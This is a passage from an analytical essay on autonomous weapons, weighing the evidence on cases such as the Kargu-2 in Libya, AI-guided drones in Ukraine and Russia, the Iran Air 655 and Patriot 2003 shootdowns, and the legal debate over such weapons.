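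Both statements could be true if the company was describing different products. The Harop, which succeeded the Harpy, carries a camera that lets an operator choose the target and call off the attack. The company may also have counted the people who load the library and pick the search area as part of "the loop". But the email's claim cannot be true of the Harpy as advertised, because nobody can approve an attack on a particular radar before the weapon has found it. The advertising was aimed at buyers, for whom autonomy is a selling point, whereas the company wrote the email to a legal researcher, two years after the UN expert Christof Heyns had named the Harpy as a lethal weapon already in use that had a degree of autonomy.

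The evidence about the Harpy's design is good, since the advertisement matches what outside specialists write. This evidence does not show how often armed forces have used the weapon that way.

Some newer weapons give people more control than older ones did. Besides the Harop, Saxon mentions the Harpoon, an American anti-ship missile whose more recent versions let a person control the final attack.

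### Libya, 2020

At the start of 2020, forces loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar controlled the roads into Tripoli, the capital. That spring the Government of National Accord, with Turkish weapons and advisers, broke out of the city and drove Haftar's forces back. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), by the investigators who monitor the UN arms embargo, says that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge.

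The investigators added that these autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, which they called a "fire, forget and find" capability. If they were right, the Kargu-2 could find, fix and finish a target after launch. Some news reports went further and took the passage as proof that an autonomous drone had killed people.

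The Panel did not write that, and its account gives no date, place or victim for any attack by a Kargu-2. The word "or" means that ordinary armed drones may have carried out the attacks on the convoys. The Panel also wrote that the weapons "remotely engaged" their targets, which usually means an operator was involved. It did mention "significant casualties", but in a passage about Haftar's air-defence systems, and it attributed them to ordinary drones and autonomous weapons together.

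The wording about data links is also ambiguous, because a drone with terminal guidance needs no link once an operator has picked the target. The word "find" suggests that the Kargu-2 could search for targets by itself, but an operator may have used it in another mode.

The Panel based its account of how the war changed on confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, published analyses and social media. Its members travelled to Libya in late November 2020, months after the retreat. They were mainly concerned with whether foreign states had broken the embargo, which didn't depend on whether a person or a program had chosen the targets.

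The head of STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2, told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. He had an interest in saying so, and his statement does not establish how soldiers set up the drone in Libya, but nobody has published evidence that contradicts him. The Libyan case provides credible evidence that one side used a weapon with autonomous functions, but weak evidence that the weapon attacked anyone without an operator's command.

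### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both armies have used machine vision on a large scale only for the final stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. The radio link tends to fail near the target, where enemy jammers are close and the ground can block a low-flying drone's signal.

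The usual remedy is to add a small module with a camera and a chip. Its software helps operators recognise objects and lock on to one, and the drone can then steer itself to the target, according to a speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*. Viktoria Kovalchuk, a spokeswoman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that develops military technology, gave the same account in IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

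The operator therefore finds and fixes the target, with some help from software, and the drone finishes it. The drone flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres by itself, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. At an illustrative speed of 20 metres a second, that takes 5 to 50 seconds. Somebody on foot covers 7 to 70 metres in that time, which could be enough to reach a truck that had nobody near it when the operator locked on.

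The most widely quoted hit rates come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. In a passage quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), Bondar writes that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An army would then need fewer than one and a half drones per successful attack on average, instead of five to ten. She describes the improvement as three- or four-fold, but her ranges imply a factor of 3.5 to 8.

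These are broad wartime estimates, not the results of a controlled trial. Units may, for example, use their better drones against different targets or give them to different pilots. The figures also cover only the finish, not whether the operator picked the right target.

Bondar found that Ukraine was using AI to improve particular functions, such as target recognition and navigation, rather than to make whole weapons autonomous. She also found that Ukraine had no formal definition of autonomy and that its military used "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems". A drone described as "autonomous" in a Ukrainian announcement may therefore have a human pilot.

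In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airbases, the last human decision could come before the drone reached its target. IBTimes Australia, citing Ukraine's Security Service, reports that a drone that lost its signal would switch to AI navigation along a planned route and detonate its warhead after reaching and identifying a designated target. This method is closer to terminal guidance than to an area search, because someone had already designated the target and an aircraft parked at a military airbase is unlikely to stop being a military target during the drone's flight.

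### The reported "Terminator mode" test

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive and co-owner of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, described a test that went much further. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported his claim that Ukrainian forces had sent out drones two years earlier to destroy anything in a given area.

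By Kokhanovskyy's account, the military launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the drones were programmed to fly 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets. No one could watch or intervene. "There is no connection to the drone at all", Kokhanovskyy said in an interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

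If this is accurate, the machines found, fixed and finished their targets, and the last human decision was to launch them at that area. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, by craigssmith, describes this decision as approval of an attack on anything the machine identifies inside a box. People could have walked into the box during the ten-minute flight. The planners presumably assumed the area was a battlefield with few civilians left, but Kokhanovskyy's remark that the drones would kill everything they saw suggests a very broad target profile.

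The evidence for the results is thin. Nobody watched the attacks. People concluded from video taken afterwards by piloted drones that the autonomous drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Chasiv Yar was heavily contested at the time, so a shell or another drone could have killed the soldiers. If each successful drone hit a different target, three of the ten succeeded, fewer than Kokhanovskyy's claim that the weapon would leave everything dead would suggest. The other seven missed, malfunctioned or hit something that nobody recorded.

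He also stands to gain from the story. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step. But he gave his name and spoke at an event the Ukrainian embassy hosted, so he is unlikely to have invented the test outright. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the same company, told Military Times that the company leaves the decision to strike to an operator. That could be true of its current products even if the test took place.

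Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets on their own, according to Small Wars Journal. Defence industry sources described a narrower rule to New Scientist, a ban on using AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel, according to dev.ua. None of these accounts includes a date for the ban, so the test may have broken it, come before it or been an exception to it. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions, according to UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*.

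People disagree about why the test was not repeated. Kokhanovskyy blames the restrictions. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test had shown the military value of keeping people involved. UNIAN notes that nobody knows how well the drones chose and attacked targets compared with human pilots, so either explanation could be right.

Lack of hardware was probably not the main obstacle. craigssmith argues that Ukrainian companies already have the small computers and recognition models they need, along with a defence ministry dataset of more than two million hours of drone footage, so the step to autonomous attack is more a matter of doctrine than of engineering. His argument is persuasive for a drone that attacks anything it recognises on an empty stretch of front, but less so for one that must tell a soldier from a medic, which craigssmith himself considers the hardest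 technical problem.

Later statements make the test more plausible without confirming it. According to Meduza, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine was conducting tests in Russian-occupied Crimea of AI systems that select targets independently. By late August, nobody had reported deaths from those attacks. If the drones target equipment, the tests could comply with a ban that covers only attacks on people. Fedorov would like to replace most front-line infantry with sensors, automated gun turrets and drones. He expects autonomous attack systems to be the next stage of the war, followed by battles between AI-controlled drones, according to NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте*.

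Tom's Hardware reported that officials at the embassy event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, so the ban is weak evidence of what Ukraine will do next year.

### Russian drones

Most of what outsiders know about Russia's autonomous drones comes from Ukrainians who have examined the wreckage. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the V2U, a loitering munition that it said could "autonomously search for and select targets". Russia has used it in groups of two to about six, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

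Bondar's April 2026 CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that Ukrainian analysts examined intercepted V2Us and found no components through which an operator could control them, but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. Observers had also seen the drones select targets independently and use visual markings to coordinate as a group. Bondar concludes that the V2U marks a shift towards fully autonomous weapons. A year earlier, she had told Nover in an interview for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine.

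The missing radio is good evidence that nobody could stop a V2U after launch. It is weaker evidence that the drone chose its own target, because a drone without a radio can also fly to a fixed point entered before launch. The case that the V2U selects its own targets depends on its software and behaviour, which outsiders have seen less of.

Claims about another Russian drone, the MS001, are harder to assess. The Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov wrote on LinkedIn that it "doesn't carry coordinates, it thinks", according to IBTimes Australia. The drone reportedly had thermal imaging and equipment for communicating with other drones, but neither feature shows whether a person or the drone itself selects the targets.

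The best-documented deaths came on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. The drone, a cheap model called the Molniya, was flying in a group of about six.

According to Meduza, Ukrainian officials and drone experts think no person controlled the drone, for several reasons. The drones in the group had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting radio signals. In the wreckage, investigators found a small commercial computer made by the American chip company Nvidia. Its contents were not encrypted, so they could see stored pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course. They also said the code showed which kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

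The computer alone is weak evidence that a drone chooses its own targets, because many drones carry such chips, and one could equally support terminal guidance after a person has locked on. TechRadar noted in July that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip was inside a recovered Molniya. Reporters from The New York Times later saw and photographed Nvidia modules in two such drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The conclusion about that drone therefore depends partly on its resemblance to others. The published reading of the code also comes from one side in the war.

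It is also uncertain how much of the targeting the drone did itself. According to Meduza, experts believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, and the drone then selects something there to hit, such as propane tanks. IBTimes Australia writes instead that operators sent it to the vicinity of the station, where it identified its precise target.

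In Meduza's account, a person had decided to attack a petrol station, and the software chose only which part of it to hit. The Pentagon might classify such a weapon as semi-autonomous, and whoever entered the destination would be mainly responsible for attacking a civilian site. In IBTimes Australia's account, the drone was searching an area and might have struck a tank elsewhere that nobody had considered. In both accounts, nobody could have called off the attack when people appeared on the camera.

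Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Testing them there would be troubling because a city contains many civilian objects that could match a target profile, and many people who could be standing near them.

### Which killing was the first?

Several of these events have been reported as a first, but the claims differ in scope, so all three could be true. New Scientist wrote of the first human soldiers killed by fully autonomous drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) concerns civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reported that experts believe the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia were the first that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

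Small Wars Journal's broader claim is more doubtful. It called the Chasiv Yar test, if confirmed, the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal weapons against people in combat. In 2021, the Panel on Libya had already reported attacks on retreating troops, though it did not show that autonomous weapons had carried them out. According to dev.ua, New Scientist also referred to reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones had found and attacked vehicles without human help. People may well have been inside those vehicles, and a claim that counts only attacks aimed at soldiers on foot would exclude such attacks.

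The answer also depends on the definition. If mines are autonomous weapons, as the ICRC holds, such weapons killed people long before drones existed. A Harpy that destroyed a radar and killed its crew would also count, although its target profile describes a radar rather than people. The recent claims make sense only for a narrower category, roughly drones that use AI to search for a target, select it and kill someone when nobody can intervene.

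To belong in that category, a case needs evidence on three separate points.

| Case | That nobody could intervene | That software selected the target | That the weapon killed someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | The Panel's statement that the weapons needed no data link | The Panel's word "find", which STM's account contradicts | No death linked to a Kargu-2 |
| Near Chasiv Yar, mid-2024 | Kokhanovskyy's statement | Kokhanovskyy's statement | Video from later flights, which nobody has published |
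| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | No antennas and no radio signals, according to Ukrainian investigators | The investigators' reading of the code, though an operator may have chosen the site | Three identified victims |

The Zaporizhzhia case has the strongest physical evidence, but it is unclear how much of the targeting was left to the machine. The Chasiv Yar test would fit the category much better, because the drones supposedly had no particular target when they took off, but nearly everything known about it comes from one man with a product to sell. If his account is true, it is the earliest case here in which someone knowingly sent AI-controlled drones to find and kill people. The Libyan case is earlier, but it does not meet the third point, and whether it meets the second is disputed.

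Different records would settle each case. For Chasiv Yar, the Ukrainian military could release the launch orders, the drones' settings and the video from the later flights. The orders and settings would show whether anyone had picked a target, and the video might show whether the damage matched the drones' warheads. Recordings made on board the drones would be better evidence, but they probably did not survive the impact.

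In the Zaporizhzhia case, some of the Russian drones failed to explode, so their software survives. Ukraine could let an independent laboratory examine one. The stored mission would show whether an operator had selected a particular petrol station or only an area, and tests of the code could show what the drone does when several possible targets are in view. Investigators would still need fragments from the site to show that the drone that killed the three people carried the same software.

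In Libya, investigators would need a Kargu-2 recovered from a known attack, with its settings intact, or testimony from the people who launched it. After more than six years, such evidence may no longer exist.

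## Sea and land: defensive guns, mines, sentries and vehicles

Ships and armoured vehicles carried weapons that fire without a person's approval long before armed drones did. Boulanin and Verbruggen trace automatic air defence back to the Mark 56, which American engineers developed during the Second World War. They counted at least 89 countries that had automatic air defences by 2017. Most such weapons are defensive, and armed forces let them fire by themselves only when an attack leaves people too little time to respond.

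### Guns and missiles that defend ships

The Phalanx gun's target profile is based almost entirely on how an object moves. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its path would hit the ship, and whether its speed falls within a range that the crew can adjust. An aircraft that flew like a missile would pass all three tests, and guns of this kind rarely have equipment for recognising friendly aircraft. The tests are good enough at sea because few harmless things fly fast and straight at a warship.

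The ship's version of the gun can also fire at fast attack boats, but the land version, called Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen think this is mainly because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is greater on land.

Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, connects radar, computers and missiles, and can defend against attackers much farther away. The US Navy reserves the system's fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship missiles. In other situations, people decide whether to fire.

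### Iran Air flight 655

People controlled the missiles in the worst accident involving Aegis. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the flight second by second.

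The crew expected trouble. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark by mistake the year before, and the Navy had since told captains they need not wait for an attacker to shoot first. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July weekend. Iran had also moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. That morning Iranian gunboats fired at the Vincennes's helicopter, and the cruiser and another American ship opened fire on the boats. Four minutes later flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, on a route towards the fighting.

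Aegis detected the plane 87 kilometres away. It recorded a steady climb and a single identification code of a type that both civilian and military aircraft use. But the sailor responsible for identification briefly saw a second code on a separate display and announced it. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the sailor had selected the plane as it left Bandar Abbas and his equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the airport after the plane had left.

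The ship sent repeated warnings on the military and civilian emergency frequencies, and nobody answered. The pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the civilian frequency. In the ship's control room, one officer stood up and said the plane might be an airliner, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this. Rogers was also directing the battle with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks.

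Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire when the plane was 37 kilometres away, but he held off. At about 28 kilometres, the sailor who relayed information on the aircraft began to report that it was descending, although his display must have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the report on without looking at his own display. Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles hit the plane 15 kilometres from the ship, at a height of 4,100 metres.

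Afterwards, one supervisor remembered the plane being at 7,800 feet (about 2,400 metres). According to the tapes, it passed that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

Navy medical specialists suggested that the crew had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a certain event unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data.

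An automatic system would also have shot down the airliner if its instructions were to fire on any aircraft labelled "unidentified assumed hostile" that kept approaching and ignored warnings. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the crew would have given the plane that label even without the F-14 report. He pointed out that nobody had ever claimed that Aegis could identify types of aircraft. Its data on the plane's height and code were correct but did not establish that it was an airliner.

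The ship's displays contributed to the crew's mistakes. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show changes in a plane's altitude as they happened, and both admirals recommended improving the displays. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the false report that the plane was descending might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Crist censured the air-defence officer, but the defence secretary had the censure withdrawn.

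The tapes are strong evidence of what the machine recorded. The inquiry concluded that no American was negligent and that Iran shared the blame for letting the airliner fly near a battle. That conclusion deserves more caution, because the officers who reached it were judging their own service and did not have the plane's flight recorder.

The Phalanx, the weapon best known for firing by itself, played no part that day. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

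Warships still shoot down the wrong aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the error to many problems, some of them systemic.

### Torpedo mines and anti-ship missiles

The American CAPTOR, a torpedo mine that entered service around 1980 and has since been retired, was a torpedo inside a capsule moored in deep water. It listened for submarines and, when a sound matched, released the torpedo, which homed in on the target. The last human decision was to lay the mine, perhaps months earlier. Relying on such an old decision was less dangerous than it would have been on land, because submarines rarely carry civilians.

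Anti-ship missiles spend much less time waiting for a target, but there are more objects they could mistake for it. The crew often fires towards a ship beyond the horizon, and the missile switches on its seeker as it gets close. Boulanin and Verbruggen call this locking on after launch and consider it debatable whether such munitions are autonomous weapons, since a person assigned the target in advance.

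The longer the flight, the further the missile may have to search for its target. A missile flying at 250 metres a second takes 30 minutes to cover 450 kilometres. In that time a ship moving at 15 metres a second can travel 27 kilometres, and a merchant ship may have taken its place. A 50-kilometre flight lasts 200 seconds, in which the ship can move only 3 kilometres. The same missile can therefore be doing something close to terminal guidance at short range and something close to an area search at long range. Newer missiles, such as the American LRASM, are meant to pick out a particular warship from a group, which reduces the risk of hitting the wrong ship if the recognition works.

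### Systems that protect vehicles

Active protection systems shoot down rockets and missiles just before they hit an armoured vehicle. Of the weapons in this section, they leave people the least time to intervene. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is fired from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile fired from 10 metres. No person could approve or veto the shot in that time, so the crew can only choose whether to have the system switched on.

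These systems select objects as targets, but they often work near people. Many fire explosive charges, which can kill soldiers walking beside the vehicle or civilians in the street. This was one reason the United States, which pioneered the technology, had not formally adopted any by 2017. Israel used its Trophy system in Gaza in 2014 and reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles than in Lebanon in 2006. The system itself reportedly caused no civilian casualties. These results are encouraging, but they come from one short war.

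Published details suggest that a Trophy on an uncrewed vehicle shuts down if the vehicle loses contact with its operator. Its designers thus gave up some protection to keep the system under human supervision, even though the supervisor could never stop an individual shot.

### Patriot and the friendly aircraft of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each attack, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

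The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War crews needed it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for step-by-step human control. Hawley says the apparent success made the Army complacent. In 1992 he warned colleagues against relying on the automatic mode, but the warning had no effect.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how several faults combined to cause the loss of the Tornado.

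The Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because the plane was descending towards the battery. The computer's criteria were very broad, since its programmers had based them on missiles worldwide rather than on those Iraq had. The Tornado should have answered an electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, but its equipment had failed, probably through a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A second, simpler set of codes might have identified the plane, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

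The crew had about a minute to decide. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace. They believed the plane was a missile coming for them, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

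British investigators listed the battery's "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that it had little connection to its headquarters, not that it fired by itself. US Central Command put more weight on the Tornado's failed equipment and found that the battery's crew had acted in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British account is more useful because it also covers the faults that would have remained if the Tornado's equipment had worked.

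The second aircraft, on 2 April, was an American F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts of the incident conflict. According to Central Command's findings, as summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded it as a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake. Each report increased confidence in the identification, and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

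According to Hawley, however, commanders had kept Patriot in automatic mode after the Tornado's loss but put the launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at the command centre, who wanted only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired.

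The two accounts are compatible in part. Interference would help explain how operators could mistake a jet for a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary did not explain. But the accounts differ on the last human decision, which was to fire in Central Command's version and to get ready in Hawley's. Hawley later studied the accidents for the Army, and his version explains how an attack could follow from an order that nobody meant as an order to attack. However, he was writing 14 years later, and only a summary of Central Command's findings is public, so it remains unclear which order was given.

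In both versions, extra checks did not help. Agreement between two batteries is weak confirmation if they use the same type of radar and software. Keeping launchers on standby was a safeguard only if everyone remembered which mode the system was in.

| Aircraft | What the machine did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Recorded the right height and code, but could not identify the type of aircraft | Linked another aircraft's code to the airliner, reported a descent that never happened, and fired |
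| Tornado | Classified the plane as a missile | Set criteria that were too broad, left the battery without some codes and communications, then trusted the classification and fired |
| F/A-18 | Showed an incoming missile and, in Hawley's account, launched by itself | Treated repeated reports as confirmation and ordered a launch or, in Hawley's account, ordered the launchers made ready |

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

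These figures are a real example of the problem with rare targets. Patriot attacked friendly aircraft only twice in 41,000 flights, or about once in 20,000. But it attacked only 11 objects in all, nine missiles and the two aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were against friends. Even a very reliable system will make such mistakes when friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

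The Board called for more operator control, better links between air-defence systems and repairs to the equipment for identifying friends, which had also performed badly in exercises. The links and repairs matter at least as much as operator control, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a say in the decision but lacked information that might have led them to disagree with the computer. Operators also find it hard to stay attentive. Hawley quotes an Army general who described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

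### Landmines and sentry guns

A landmine is the simplest weapon that attacks without human approval. The pressure that reveals the target also sets off the explosion, so find, fix and finish happen at once.

Mines are also the main exception to the lack of protest. The 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines that explode when a person approaches or touches them. It does not cover similar explosives that a soldier sets off by command, or mines made to destroy vehicles. More than 160 countries joined, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia.

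Sentry guns detect people with a camera instead of a mine's buried fuse. South Korea developed the SGR-A1 to watch its border with North Korea, and people have argued for years over whether it could fire by itself. According to a 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University, it had a fully automatic mode. In 2010 a spokesman for its maker, Samsung Techwin, said that the robots could watch automatically but could not automatically fire at what they detected. Boulanin and Verbruggen also report that the gun could only alert an operator, who then took control, spoke to the person through a loudspeaker and decided whether to shoot.

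Samsung had a commercial reason to play down the gun's autonomy, and the gun could have had an automatic mode that nobody used. No public record shows it firing at a person by itself. Boulanin and Verbruggen add that South Korea never placed it inside the Demilitarized Zone, where the armistice forbids such weapons, though the army tested it in Afghanistan and Iraq. It has since retired the gun.

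There is much less doubt about another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II. Its maker, DODAAM, originally built it to carry out every step by itself, including warning people aloud. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM offered modes with a human in, on or out of the loop. It told reporters that every customer had chosen the human-in-the-loop mode, in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. This is the company's own claim, but it suggests that armed forces were reluctant to let a machine shoot people, even at a guarded perimeter.

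Some lawyers have argued that a fully automatic sentry gun could be lawful in a place like the Demilitarized Zone, where an army can reasonably assume that no civilians are present. That assumption is weaker at a border that refugees or defectors might cross.

### Uncrewed boats and ground robots

Many of the newest armed machines at sea and on land are less autonomous than the Phalanx. In May 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that missiles from its Magura sea drones had shot down two Russian fighter jets. Operators watch video and steer these boats remotely over a satellite link.

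Operators also steer most of the armed ground robots reported in Ukraine. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv with ground vehicles and aerial drones instead of infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely. Full autonomy is harder on land because a robot has to cross mud, craters and rubble before it can look for a target.

Remote control also let operators accept a surrender, which an automatic gun might have prevented. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots without any Ukrainian infantry present. An operator who saw them give up could hold fire and direct them to Ukrainian lines.

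### Why some of these weapons caused little protest

Accepted and contested weapons differ mainly in what they attack, where they are, whether they roam and how long they operate after the last human decision.

| Weapon | Target | Surroundings | Does it roam? | Time in operation | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Missiles, aircraft, boats | Mostly open sea | No, it stays on its ship | Seconds per attack, though it may be on for hours | Little protest |
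| Vehicle protection | Rockets and missiles | Anywhere, including towns | No, it stays on its vehicle | Fractions of a second per attack | Little protest, some military concern |
| Patriot | Missiles and aircraft | Often busy airspace | No | About a minute per attack | Inquiries and reforms |
| Torpedo mine | Submarines | Deep water | Only the released torpedo | Months | Little protest |
| Anti-personnel mine | People | Often fields and paths | No | Years | Banned by most countries |
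| Automatic sentry gun | People | Guarded borders and bases | No | Continuous | Contested |
| Radar-hunting drone | Radars | A wide area | Yes | Hours | Contested |

Whether the weapon targets people seems to matter most. Anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines can lie in the same field for the same number of years, but only anti-personnel mines are subject to the 1997 ban. A sentry gun and a Phalanx are both guns that stay in one place, but the sentry gun is far more controversial. The distinction is imperfect, because a weapon whose target profile describes only an aircraft can still kill the people inside. The missiles fired at flight 655 killed everyone aboard.

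Crowded surroundings explain much of what went wrong with Patriot, and a weapon's surroundings are harder to control when it roams. A commander can study the land around a fixed gun and keep civilians away from it, but a roaming weapon may reach places that nobody has checked. Surroundings also change over time, since a landmine stays in one place for years while different people come to live and work around it.

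Politics probably also helps explain why defensive guns have drawn little protest. They protect the crews who use them, and most were in service long before campaigners began organising against autonomous weapons in 2012. The Patriot accidents killed three airmen but led to no movement to ban Patriot, so limited protest is poor evidence that a weapon is safe.

A weapon's good record does not carry over when armed forces move it somewhere else. An engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode was based on logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flew there, and hesitating could have meant losing a city. Patriot applied similar logic at heights where thousands of friendly aircraft were flying.

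## Whether such weapons can obey the law of war

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that fully autonomous weapons could not obey the law of war. It called on governments to ban them in advance, partly because machines lack the human qualities that restrain soldiers from killing civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, made the main reply in *Out of the Loop*. They argued that the campaigners had confused a weapon that is unlawful in itself with the unlawful use of a lawful one.

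Some weapons, such as biological weapons, are unlawful even against enemy troops, while others, such as rifles, are lawful but can be used unlawfully, for example to shoot a prisoner. Schmitt and Thurnher's closest comparison to an autonomous weapon is the Scud, an inaccurate missile that Iraq fired at cities in the 1991 Gulf War. Those attacks were unlawful because the missile could not reliably hit any military target in a city. But Iraq could lawfully have fired it at troops in the open desert, so the Scud was not unlawful in itself.

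Schmitt and Thurnher apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. Even one that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian can be lawful where there are no civilians, for example against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. Its users must be able to confine it to that area, and arguably to a limited time, since few places stay empty. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage, although the radar-hunting Harpy had existed for about two decades. The Harpy still fits their argument, because its legality depends on where people send it.

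The ICRC accepts that some autonomous weapons can be lawful, but its test is stricter than Schmitt and Thurnher's. The ICRC asks whether armed forces can use a weapon lawfully in all the circumstances they normally expect, whereas Schmitt and Thurnher condemn a weapon only if armed forces could not use it lawfully in any of the circumstances it is intended for. Suppose an army buys a weapon for deserts and towns, but it is reliable only in deserts. Schmitt and Thurnher would let the army keep it but forbid its use in towns. Under the ICRC's test, the weapon would fail unless the army dropped towns from its plans. The stricter test seems safer, because troops in trouble in a town are likely to use whatever weapons they have.

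The ICRC also considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it does. It compares using such a weapon to "blind firing".

### Distinction: civilians, the wounded and surrender

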